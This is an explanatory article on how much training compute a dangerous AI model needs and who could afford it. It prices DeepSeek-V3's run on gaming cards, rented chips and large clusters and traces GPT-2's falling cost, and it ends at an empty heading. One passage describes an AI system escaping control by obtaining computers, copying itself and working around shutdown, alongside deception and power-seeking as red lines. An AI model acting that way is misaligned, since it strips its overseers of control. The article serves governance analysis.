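# Consumer graphics cards, rented chips and large clusters: who could train a dangerous AI model?

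## Training compute and the question of a minimum

Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic used to make an AI model. A model is essentially a long list of numbers called parameters. Developers train it by showing it a huge number of examples, mostly text for a language model, and adjusting the parameters after each batch so that its predictions improve slightly. This work runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Consumer GPUs, or gaming cards, are sold for home PCs. Datacentre GPUs, such as Nvidia's H100, have more memory and faster links to other chips, and cloud companies rent them out by the hour. Leading developers join tens or hundreds of thousands of them into clusters.

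Debates about who could build a dangerous AI model, and how a government might stop them, often focus on compute because arithmetic can be counted and chips are physical objects. If training such a model takes a vast cluster, only a few companies and states could do it, and inspectors can find them, but if a gaming card is enough, inspection is close to hopeless. Whether inspection can work therefore depends largely on how much compute is the minimum needed, if there is a minimum at all.

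### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. The AXRP podcast episode *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI* (2024) defines one such operation as a computer multiplying or adding two numbers. ("Floating-point" is the format computers use for non-integer numbers.) FLOP is the total number of operations, while FLOP/s is a chip's speed in operations per second. Some writers use "FLOPs" for both.

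For language models there is a handy rule for the total, which Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived from the structure of the transformer, the design behind most current models. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running one token through the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a pass in the opposite direction, which works out how each parameter should change and costs roughly twice as much as the first. That makes 2 + 4 = 6:

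training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a small model with 3.8 billion parameters, trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens, and then by six, gives about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, nearly 7,000 times as much.

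The rule is rough. In many recent models, each token passes through only part of the network (a "mixture of experts"), and Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database, counts only the active part. Even the estimates that Epoch labels "confident" may be off by a factor of three either way, and the speculative ones by about thirty. A 50% gap between two training runs therefore means very little, though a hundredfold gap is meaningful.

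### From arithmetic to time

To turn a total into a duration, divide it by the speed at which the hardware really works:

time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of its advertised speed that a chip achieves during a training run. Epoch AI estimates that it is typically 30–50% in large runs. An H100 peaks at just under 10^15 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, one H100 would take six years to train the Commission's small model, and a hundred would take about three weeks. Training Grok 4 would take 40,000 years on one H100, or about five months on 100,000.

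In theory, then, a group with little money could use fewer chips and train for longer, but in practice this helps only a little. Epoch AI sees economic reasons to keep training runs under about nine months. In that time, one H100 at 40% utilization performs roughly 9 × 10^21 FLOP, an eighth of what the small model took. A secretive group might accept a longer run than a company would, but hardly one a thousand times longer.

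Utilisation, one of the terms in the formula, depends partly on memory, because a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them and needs room to hold them. *All About Rooflines*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's 2025 textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, describes three limits: the speed of the arithmetic, the rate at which data can move, and the size of the memory. Arithmetic and data transfer can mostly happen at the same time, so the slower of the two determines how long a job takes. If the arithmetic is slower, the job is compute-bound and makes good use of the chip. If the transfer is slower, the job is communication-bound and some of the chip's speed goes unused. An H100 can perform about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its memory, so a program has to perform many operations on each number it fetches to keep the chip busy. Training can do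 this because it processes many tokens at once, but the textbook's introduction warns that a chip slowed by moving parameters may reach only a tenth of its rated speed.

Large models also do not fit on one chip, so developers split them across many. The chips must keep exchanging partial results before the calculation can continue, and the interconnect between them is much slower than a chip's own memory, about 18 times slower in one of the textbook's examples. Adding up the advertised speeds of ten thousand gaming cards therefore gives only an upper limit, and their actual combined speed may be far lower.

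### Training a model, adapting it, running it

Training a dangerous model from scratch is more expensive than getting hold of an existing one. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

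Fine-tuning trains a finished model further on narrower material. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that this typically takes less than 1% of the original compute. For the Commission's small model, it would take at most three weeks on a single H100. Distillation is a related method in which a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have done this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation spreads an ability with few resources, but somebody must first have trained a teacher that has it.

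Running a model takes even less compute. Without a backward pass, it needs only 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a 1,000-token answer from the small model takes about ten billion times less arithmetic than its training. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. This matters most for open-weight models, because anyone can download the parameters and somebody else has already paid for the training. The distinction between training and running a model has become a little less clear, since newer models can reason at length before they answer, and the extra compute this takes adds ability that the training total does not capture.

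### What "dangerous" means

Bengio and colleagues describe the three kinds of danger that dominate these debates. A model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, for example by explaining laboratory procedures at an expert's level. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons. A model might also find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them, which would make serious cyberattacks easier. In one competition an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Finally, an AI system might come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) includes similar dangers in its list of "red lines", with unauthorised self-replication, deception and power-seeking as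 separate items.

Some writers use a broader definition. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, also counts as "catastrophically dangerous" any model that could substantially help to develop a harmful successor, and any model that someone could modify into a harmful one. A harmless model that becomes harmful after a little fine-tuning is therefore dangerous under Barnett's definition but not under the narrower one, so Barnett's definition gives a lower minimum for training compute.

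There is no reason to expect these abilities to need the same amount of training compute. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that models for different kinds of data use vastly different amounts. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models. They make an exception for biology, where a specialised model of how viral proteins interact with their hosts might help a weapon-maker and need little compute. Cyberattack draws on programming skill, which developers already spend heavily to train into their general models. Escape from control looks like the most demanding of the three, because a system that obtains its own computers, copies itself onto them and works around attempts to shut it down has to be good at many things for a long time.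 This ranking is a guess, though, and the ability required also varies within each kind of danger. Helping a novice follow a known recipe takes much less ability than helping an expert design something new.

### The compute floor

The compute floor is the least training compute that could give a model a specific dangerous ability, using the methods and data available on a specific date. It has no definite value unless both the ability and the date are given.

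The date matters because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Estimates of how fast this happens vary. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate that the compute needed falls sixfold each year, and a second method gives about ninefold, with a range from 3 to 40. Barnett cites estimates from 3 to 60. As an illustration, suppose some ability takes 10^26 FLOP today, which is about 11,000 H100s running for nine months. In three years, it would take about 400 H100s for the same nine months if the compute needed fell threefold each year, or about 50 if it fell sixfold. If it fell sixtyfold each year, a single H100 would finish in two weeks.

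The last figure is doubtful, partly because it extrapolates the highest estimate over three years. In addition, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. If that is right, part of the apparent saving in compute is available only to people with large budgets, and somebody with one chip may benefit much less than somebody training at 10^25 FLOP.

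A successful training run also shows only that a certain amount of compute was enough, and a tenth of it might have been enough too. For example, Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any other model, yet assessors did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. A small run that fails doesn't establish the minimum either, since a better method might have succeeded with the same compute. Reported figures can also understate the total compute. The European Commission lets companies leave out exploratory experiments and the compute behind a teacher model, so a student model can seem to have taken far less compute than the whole effort that produced it.

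MIRI wants a treaty that includes FLOP limits, but its *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* states that nobody knows how many FLOP any notable dangerous ability requires. The scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues found relate compute to a model's error in predicting text, but nobody has a reliable way to translate that error into, say, skill at designing a pathogen. The laws also hold only when methods and data quality stay fixed.

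### Only the richest, or sooner or later anyone

Because so little has been measured directly, people rely on intuition. One intuition is that only the richest developers can train a dangerous model, which would follow if only frontier models were dangerous. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), only a few companies can train frontier models, and each does so once or twice a year. The frontier is also getting harder for others to reach, since Epoch AI estimates that its training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

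The opposite intuition is that anyone will eventually be able to train a dangerous model. Pilz and colleagues note that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Compute levels first reached by a single company are also soon reached by many models. The first model that Epoch AI estimates used more than 10^26 FLOP came out in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. People who cannot train a model may also soon be able to get a similarly capable one for free. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* placed the best open-weight model only six to seven months behind closed models in cyber ability. Barnett concludes that if one consumer GPU were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible.

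Both intuitions about who can train what can be right. In the model that Pilz and colleagues propose, every gain in efficiency lowers the price of a given ability, until a mid-sized company and eventually an individual can afford it. It also raises what the biggest spenders can get for their money, so they stay ahead. The two camps can still disagree about whether being ahead helps. It might help in cybersecurity, if the leaders' stronger models find and repair flaws before weaker models exploit them. But in biology, even a much better model may fail to find a cure for a toxin that a weaker one designed.

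## DeepSeek-V3 priced on gaming cards, rented chips and a large cluster

Few developers publish enough about a training run for outsiders to work out what it would cost on other hardware. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, did so for its language model DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the size of the model, the amount of training text, the number of chips and the hours they ran. The model is now two years old and well behind the best current models, but in DeepSeek's own tests it did about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two leading closed models of the time. Those tests covered knowledge, mathematics and programming but not dangerous abilities, so the run does not show the least computation needed for any dangerous ability. It is still a useful reference because it produced a model that once matched the best, and the computation it took can be priced on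 any chip.

### The run

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, but only 37 billion of them take part in processing any one token. The model is a mixture of experts. Most of its 61 layers contain 257 small networks, one of which handles every token, while a routing step selects eight of the others. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Counting only the active parameters, the formula for training compute gives:

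6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 44 times as much as the European Commission's small model took, and about 1/150 of the estimate for Grok 4. If DeepSeek-V3 had used all 671 billion parameters for every token, the total would have been 18 times as high.

DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia sold in China with slower links to comply with US export rules. The main stage of training took 2.664 million GPU-hours, a little under two months. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and the final fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took 5,000. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour, the total of 2.788 million GPU-hours would cost $5.576 million.

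DeepSeek's utilisation was about 35%. The main stage used 9.6 billion GPU-seconds, so each H800 averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a follow-up paper, the H800 resembles the H100 apart from its slower links and weaker high-precision arithmetic. The H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for training.

DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which are less precise but which the chip handles twice as fast. Measured against the chip's 8-bit peak, utilisation was only about 17%. This does not affect the comparison with gaming cards, because the RTX 5090 also doubles its speed in 8-bit numbers. The formula leaves out some of the arithmetic, such as relating the tokens in a text to one another, so the 35% figure is slightly too low.

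### What the $5.6 million leaves out

The $5.6 million is an estimate, calculated by multiplying GPU-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour, but many people took it as the price of building a leading AI model. The Next Platform's *How Did DeepSeek Train Its AI Model On A Lot Less* noted that Nvidia's shares were down 17% that day, and argued that this was no coincidence, because the market for training hardware might shrink tenfold if training needed only a tenth as much of it. The Next Platform did not know whether $2 was the going rate in China.

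DeepSeek stated that the sum excludes earlier research and trial runs, some of which were large. For example, to check that 8-bit training worked, DeepSeek trained two smaller models on about a trillion tokens each and compared them with 16-bit versions. The final stage of training also used outputs from a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, which generates long chains of reasoning before its answers. The 5,000 GPU-hours for that stage do not include the compute used to create that model. The sum also excludes salaries and the cost of collecting and cleaning 14.8 trillion tokens of text.

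The $5.6 million also excludes the purchase of the cluster. An H100 cost $25,000–35,000 in July 2026, according to *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a guide from the GPU rental company Spheron. At that price, 2,048 of them would cost $51–72 million, excluding servers, a network and a building. The German news site heise online, in *DeepSeek: V3 development is said to have been much more expensive*, reported that DeepSeek was said to have access to 60,000 GPUs and that the $5.6 million was probably a small part of the total bill.

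The omissions matter most for a newcomer who had to invent DeepSeek's methods, who would spend far more than $5.6 million. A team that copied the published methods could skip much of the research, so its cost would be closer to that figure, but it would still need very good engineers. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* describes the model as extremely good for the compute it took, compared with similar models, so a less skilled team would probably get a worse model from the same 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

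### Three chips compared

The table compares the RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, with two datacentre chips, the H100 from 2022 and the current B300. Speeds, memory and links come from Nvidia's published specifications. The B300 specifications are for an eight-chip server, so the table divides them by eight. Rents are the November 2026 medians from *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which covers posted prices at 75 providers. The last row combines rent and speed.

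| | RTX 5090 | H100 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed with 16-bit numbers (trillion FLOP/s) | 210 | 989 | about 2,250 |
| Speed with 8-bit numbers (trillion FLOP/s) | 419 | 1,979 | about 4,500 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 80 GB | about 260 GB |
| Link to neighbouring chips | 128 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,800 GB/s |
| Power | 575 W | 700 W | about 1,750 W, with its share of the server |
| Purchase price | from $6,599 (list price $1,999) | $25,000–35,000 | usually sold in servers of eight |
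| Rent per hour | $0.72 | $3.92 | $9.32 |
| Rent for 10^21 FLOP at 35% utilisation | $2,700 | $3,100 | $3,300 |

The highest speed in Nvidia's specification for the RTX 5090 is 3,352 trillion operations per second, sixteen times the speed in the first row of the table. It applies only to 4-bit numbers and to models in which half the parameters are zero, so that the chip can skip them. Ordinary training cannot skip parameters this way and mostly needs more precise numbers, so using the highest speed would underestimate the training time on a gaming PC by a factor of sixteen. The H100's specification also assumes that half the parameters are zero, so the table halves its speeds.

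An H100 calculates 4.7 times as fast as an RTX 5090, has 2.5 times the memory and has a link to neighbouring chips that is seven times as fast. The gaming card has no special connector for other cards, so it relies on PCI Express, the general-purpose slot on a PC's motherboard. The gaming card also uses nearly four times as much electricity for the same arithmetic. The gap is growing because Nvidia's next datacentre chip, the Rubin, is now in full production. A Rubin performs 4,000 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, nineteen times as many as the gaming card, and comes in racks of 72 with links of 3,000 GB/s.

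The last row of the table shows that gaming cards cost only about 13% less per operation to rent than H100s. This is perhaps surprising, since people often think of gaming cards as the cheap way to get compute.

### How prices moved in 2026

Gaming cards used to have a large price advantage. Nvidia announced the RTX 5090 in January 2025 at $1,999, and shops still sold it for about $2,250 that September. By 1 September 2026 it cost at least $5,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*. Two weeks later, American online shops had run out and independent sellers were asking $6,500–9,500, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*. When the card returned in November, the lowest price at Newegg, a large American retailer, was $6,599, or 3.3 times the list price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia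 RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*.

Cheaper cards also rose in price, though less steeply. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the lowest in-stock prices in ten countries, found that graphics cards had become 35% more expensive in three months.

Tom's Hardware blames demand from AI. This is partly because of memory, since a graphics card with 32 GB of fast memory is clearly exposed to rising memory prices. The three companies that make most of the fast memory for AI chips also supply memory for phones, cars and games consoles, and Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* reports that demand for AI chips drove up prices in all of these industries in 2025. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that early in 2026 the contract prices of common kinds of computer memory were heading for four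 to five times their level a year before.

Datacentre rents rose as well, but by much less. SemiAnalysis found that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose by nearly 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Rents without a long commitment kept rising in the autumn. IntuitionLabs found from providers' price lists that between August and October, Amazon's prepaid H100 rate rose by 15%, from $5.19 to $5.97, and that of Runpod, a smaller provider, rose by 21% to $3.99. According to SemiAnalysis, the market had expected rents for the H100, which is four years old, to drop considerably as newer chips arrived. Instead, companies that run AI agents and open-weight models for customers took up the spare capacity. The chip's purchase price has hardly changed from $34,000 at release.

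At list price, a dollar spent on RTX 5090s bought about three times as much speed as a dollar spent on H100s, but in November 2026 the two bought about the same. Epoch AI finds that the performance per dollar of AI chips has doubled roughly every two and a half years, but this trend is based on release prices, so it doesn't show that compute became more expensive for buyers in 2026.

### On gaming cards

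Suppose an RTX 5090 reaches 35% of its peak speed, as DeepSeek's chips did. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, which gives:

209.5 trillion FLOP/s × 0.35 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP a year

At that rate, one card would take about 1,400 years to perform the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. A developer would need about 1,900 cards to finish within nine months. They would cost $12.5 million at Newegg's November price, or $3.8 million at list price. They would draw about 1.1 megawatts, roughly as much as 900 American homes, and use about $700,000 of electricity at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Matching DeepSeek's pace of under two months would take about 9,600 cards, which would cost $63 million at Newegg's price, about as much as 2,048 H100s.

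These sums treat the cards as if each could work through its share without waiting for the others. In reality the model has to fit into their memory. DeepSeek stored several numbers for each parameter during training. The parameter itself and its gradient, which determines the next adjustment, took 4 bytes each. Two running averages that steady the adjustments took 2 bytes each. A working copy in 8-bit numbers adds another byte, so the total is about 13 bytes per parameter:

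13 bytes × 671 billion ≈ 8.7 trillion bytes, or 8,700 GB

Holding that much takes about 270 RTX 5090s, 110 H100s or 34 B300s, and the calculation's intermediate results need additional memory. With only 270 RTX 5090s, the run would take more than five years.

The mixture-of-experts design makes the memory problem worse for gaming cards. It saves arithmetic but no memory, since all the parameters must be stored and the model may use any of them for the next token. An ordinary model with 37 billion parameters would take as much arithmetic as DeepSeek-V3 and fit on 16 cards, though it would be less capable. A single card has room for about 2.4 billion parameters at 13 bytes each, fewer than the 3.8 billion in the Commission's small model. The owner could move some of the data to the PC's ordinary memory, but the card would then fetch it through a connection at least fourteen times slower than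 its own memory.

Communication between cards is a bigger obstacle. DeepSeek's engineers also had to cope with slow links. The H800 connects to other chips in the same server at 400 GB/s, compared with 900 GB/s for the H100. Each chip had a 50 GB/s network connection to other servers. DeepSeek found that, with the experts spread over many servers, the chips would spend about as long exchanging data as calculating, so its engineers wrote a schedule that does both at the same time. They also limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on every chip only to move data. DeepSeek achieved the 35% utilisation with these measures in place.

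If the same design were trained on gaming PCs joined by an ordinary one-gigabit network, the network would carry 0.125 GB/s, which is 400 times slower than DeepSeek's. An RTX 5090 calculates 4.7 times more slowly than an H800, so its connection can be 4.7 times slower without causing delays. That still leaves the network about 85 times too slow. Exchanging data would take 85 times as long as the arithmetic, and the 1,400 card-years would become roughly 120,000. To avoid the delay, every card would need its own network connection of about 85 gigabits per second. Such equipment exists, but installing it for 1,900 cards would mean building a datacentre, and there would be little reason to fill it with gaming cards instead of datacentre chips.

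The figure of 120,000 card-years is for copying DeepSeek's design without changes, which nobody would attempt. A developer who had only gaming cards would choose a smaller model and a method that exchanges data less often. This would greatly reduce the number of card-years, but the model would probably be somewhat less capable. The 1,400 card-years are a lower limit for this amount of arithmetic, and how far a real run would exceed it depends mostly on the network and the engineers.

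### On rented chips

At the November 2026 median of $3.92 an hour, DeepSeek's 2.788 million GPU-hours on H100s would cost $10.9 million, nearly twice the published figure. The run would cost $19 million at Amazon's standard rate of $6.88, and $5 million at the median H100 rate of $1.79 from Lium, a cheap provider in Sarı's index. Customers who reserve chips in advance pay a median of $3.26, or $9.1 million for the run.

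Renting RTX 5090s instead would cost about $9 million if they reached 35% utilisation. At 30% they would save nothing, and without a fast network their utilisation would be far below 30%.

The posted prices also apply only if there are chips available to rent. Sarı could confirm availability for only 30% of H100 listings and 35% of RTX 5090 listings in November, although many of the others gave no information either way. Large blocks of chips are especially scarce. When SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or similar chips in early 2026, half the providers it asked had sold out. DeepSeek's run needs 32 times as many, all in one place and on one fast network.

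Most large providers also prefer customers who sign for at least a year. At SemiAnalysis' March price of $2.35 per chip per hour, renting 2,048 H100s for a year costs $42 million, about four times the price of the run itself. The customer could use the chips for experiments during the other ten months, and DeepSeek's history suggests that a developer needs those experiments anyway. But for a group that wants to train one model and disappear, $42 million may be a more realistic price than $11 million.

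### On a large cluster

SemiAnalysis describes AI companies renting sites of 50 or 100 megawatts for four to five years. These sites hold about 24,000 to 48,000 B300 chips. At 35% utilisation, 48,000 of them could do the arithmetic for training DeepSeek-V3 in one day. Sarı's median price for reserved B300s is $5.02 per chip per hour, so that day would cost about $5.8 million, and a year about $2.1 billion. Companies negotiate these contracts privately, so the real price may be quite different. Nvidia says a 100-megawatt site would hold 40,000 of its newer Rubin chips. Those could do the same arithmetic in about 16 hours.

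Even these sites are small by the standards of the leading developers. Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at close to $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. At that rate the company spends $5.6 million in an hour and a quarter, though much of the money goes on serving customers rather than training. In the same quarter Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped processors with the capacity of 2 million H100s. If someone could connect them all and use them as efficiently as DeepSeek used its H800s, the main stage of the run would take 80 minutes. The largest AI data centre is Colossus 2, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

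An operation costs about as much on a large cluster as it does elsewhere, but the cluster finishes a run much sooner. In the two months that DeepSeek needed for a single run, a company with 48,000 B300s could make nearly 60 of the same size and learn from each. DeepSeek reports that its training was remarkably stable and that it never had to restart from an earlier point. A group that takes nine months over one run on gaming cards can't count on the same stability, and if it discovers a mistake in the eighth month, it has lost most of a year. Nobody knows in advance how much compute a dangerous ability takes or which method would produce it, so a developer who can try many times is much more likely to find out.

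The largest training runs are out of reach of gaming cards even on the most generous assumptions. Training Grok 4 took an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which would take one RTX 5090 about 216,000 years. Finishing in nine months would take 290,000 cards, which would cost $1.9 billion and draw about 170 megawatts. These figures again leave out the limits of memory and of the links between cards.

Inspectors would easily find such a site, but a cluster the size of DeepSeek's would be harder to find. According to Epoch AI, the five largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025, and DeepSeek's cluster used 2,048, or about one in ten thousand.

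### Who can afford which route

A hobbyist with one RTX 5090 can perform about 2.3 × 10^21 FLOP a year, 1/1,400 of the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3. Spending the card's price, $6,600, on rented H100s buys about as much computation as a year on the card. Eight rented chips would finish it in nine days and have enough memory for a larger model. The gaming card is the better choice only if the hobbyist wants to keep using it afterwards or keep the work private. Neither option comes close to the DeepSeek-V3 run, but nobody has to repeat that run to get the model, because its weights are openly available.

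A university group might own a server with eight H100s, whose chips alone cost $200,000–280,000. Training DeepSeek-V3 on it would take 40 years, and the model would not fit into its memory. In nine months, the server could just about train the Commission's small model. But if the compute needed to match DeepSeek-V3 has fallen sixfold a year since 2024, eight H100s could now train an equally capable model in a little over a year, and a few dozen could do it in about three months.

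Rent of $11 million is a serious expense for a start-up, but it could be raised, as investors have funded far larger computing bills. It would be harder to find 2,048 chips that are free at the same time, commit to them for a year and hire people who can reach 35% utilisation. A criminal or terrorist organisation with the same money would have these problems too. It would also have to hide what it was doing from the provider or, if it bought gaming cards, explain why it was using a megawatt of electricity.

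Large AI companies could complete a training run of this size in a little over a day. Cost does not restrain them at this scale, so whether they train a dangerous model depends on their own caution or on regulation.

States vary more than any of the others. Nearly every government could find $11 million, and a rich one can do much more. Nvidia is working with the company Noetra on a national cluster for Japan with 27,500 Rubin chips, which would do the arithmetic for training DeepSeek-V3 in about a day. A poor state, or one that the United States does not allow to buy advanced chips, may have the money but lack the hardware or the engineers. Gaming cards would not help such a state much, because a state that could gather several thousand of them and build a fast enough network would already have most of what it takes to run a proper datacentre.

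## GPT-2 retrained: how fast the cost of a given ability falls

The prices worked out for DeepSeek-V3 apply to one model and one year's methods. Measuring how quickly an ability gets cheaper requires training models to reach it twice, years apart, and GPT-2 is the best-documented case. OpenAI announced this language model in February 2019 and at first held back the largest version for fear of misuse. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, has since used an open-source project called nanochat to run a public contest to match GPT-2 as cheaply as possible.

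### The same grade of model, seven years apart

According to nanochat's *Leaderboard*, OpenAI trained GPT-2 for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. At Google's price of $8 per chip per hour, that comes to about $43,000. On 29 January 2026, Karpathy got a slightly higher score in about three hours on a single server with eight H100s. His nanochat write-up, *Beating GPT-2 for &lt;&lt;$100*, puts the cost at $73, since the server rents for about $24 an hour.

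| | GPT-2 (2019) | nanochat (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 32 TPU v3 | 8 H100 |
| Training time | 168 hours | 3.04 hours |
| Cost | about $43,000 | about $73 |
| Parameters | 1.5 billion | about 0.7 billion, plus lookup tables |
| Text processed | about 100 billion tokens (estimate) | 8.8 billion tokens |
| Training compute | about 9 × 10^20 FLOP (estimate) | 4.3 × 10^19 FLOP |
| CORE score | 0.2565 | 0.2585 |

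A new model counts as equal to GPT-2 if it matches GPT-2's CORE score, which combines 22 tests, including school science questions and multiple-choice exams. The score is noisy, so the January lead of 0.002 proves little by itself. When Karpathy repeated a later record run seven times with the same settings, the scores ranged from 0.251 to 0.268, and three fell short of GPT-2's. But five repeats of an even faster run in March averaged 0.269, comfortably above GPT-2's score.

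The two models may still differ in ways that the tests miss. Karpathy's January model learned from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), warns that this text may suit one common test without being better in general. A "GPT-2 grade" model equals GPT-2 on a set of tests, but one trained on educational pages might well be worse at, say, imitating a news story.

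A single RTX 5090 at 35% utilisation could do the arithmetic of the January run in about a week, and the model should fit in its memory. The same card would take nearly five months to do the arithmetic of OpenAI's 2019 run.

### Where the saving came from

The cost fell about 600-fold, which is the product of three separate gains:

21 (less arithmetic) × 6.3 (cheaper chips) × 4.5 (higher utilisation) ≈ 600

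Only the first of these gains is algorithmic progress in the sense of needing less compute for the same ability. The second is the increase in computing power per dollar. A TPU v3 device offered 420 trillion FLOP/s for $8 an hour, while an H100 offers 989 trillion for $3. The third comes from nanochat running its chips at 50% of their peak speed, whereas OpenAI's figures imply about 11%.

The 2019 figures are uncertain. OpenAI never published how many times GPT-2 went through its training text. Gundlach and Karpathy assume about ten passes, but Epoch AI's database uses twenty, which would double GPT-2's compute. The saving in arithmetic would then be 44-fold and the gain in utilisation only about twofold. The price is also uncertain, because Google charged $8 for a device with four chips. If OpenAI used 32 single chips, it paid closer to $11,000, and the cost has fallen about 150-fold.

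Gundlach makes a similar breakdown for an earlier replication by Karpathy, which cost $672 in 2024, and attributes a tenfold gain to hardware. But that calculation uses an H100 speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, which the chip reaches only with 8-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, the hardware gain is between five- and sixfold, close to the figure above.

A 600-fold fall in cost over seven years is a factor of 2.5 a year. The computation required fell by a factor of only 1.5 a year, or 1.7 with Epoch AI's higher estimate for GPT-2. Anyone who attributes the whole fall in cost to better algorithms will therefore greatly overestimate how fast algorithms improve. The savings from hardware can also reverse. At the November 2026 median rent of $3.92 per H100-hour, the January run would cost $95 instead of $73.

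Most of the saving in arithmetic came from using less text. nanochat's model processed about an eleventh as many tokens as GPT-2, and it has roughly half as many parameters in the layers that do most of the arithmetic. Better text made some of this possible. Karpathy had tried several other datasets without success before a switch to Nvidia's ClimbMix helped cut the record from 2.76 hours to 2.02. Moving to 8-bit numbers had saved only 4%. The next record, 1.80 hours, came from an AI system that experimented by itself on a model half as deep. The improvements it found also worked on the full-sized model. RepoPilot, a site that summarises software projects, lists a further record of 1.65 hours in mid-March, which would cost $40 at Karpathy's rental rate.

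### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz and colleagues describe falling costs with two functions. The first, hardware price performance, turns an investment of *i* dollars into a compute budget *b*. The second, algorithmic efficiency, turns the budget into performance *p*:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as a language model's error in predicting text, and not what the model can do in the world, which can change more abruptly.

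Both functions improve over time. As they do, a given performance gets cheaper, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect, and a given investment buys more performance, which they call the performance effect. For GPT-2, the access effect is the fall from $43,000 to $73. The performance effect is that $43,000 now buys about 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP at Karpathy's rent and utilisation, 28 times as much arithmetic as GPT-2 took, and training methods are better too.

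The simplest form of the model wrongly assumes that everybody keeps spending the same amount, has the same methods and can only use models they trained themselves. The leaders have raised their spending much faster than others. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million in 2023. The leaders have also become secretive; OpenAI described GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019 but published almost none of this for GPT-4. Higher spending and secrecy both lengthen the lead of large developers. But that lead can disappear in a day if a developer publishes a model's parameters or somebody steals them, because others can then use the model without training it.

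Developers with bigger budgets also lose some of their lead where better performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and spending more on them has achieved almost nothing since. Some dangerous abilities may have a similar ceiling. Once a model can explain every step of a known recipe to a novice, a better model can't add much, and developers with smaller budgets eventually catch up.

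### Who meets a dangerous ability first

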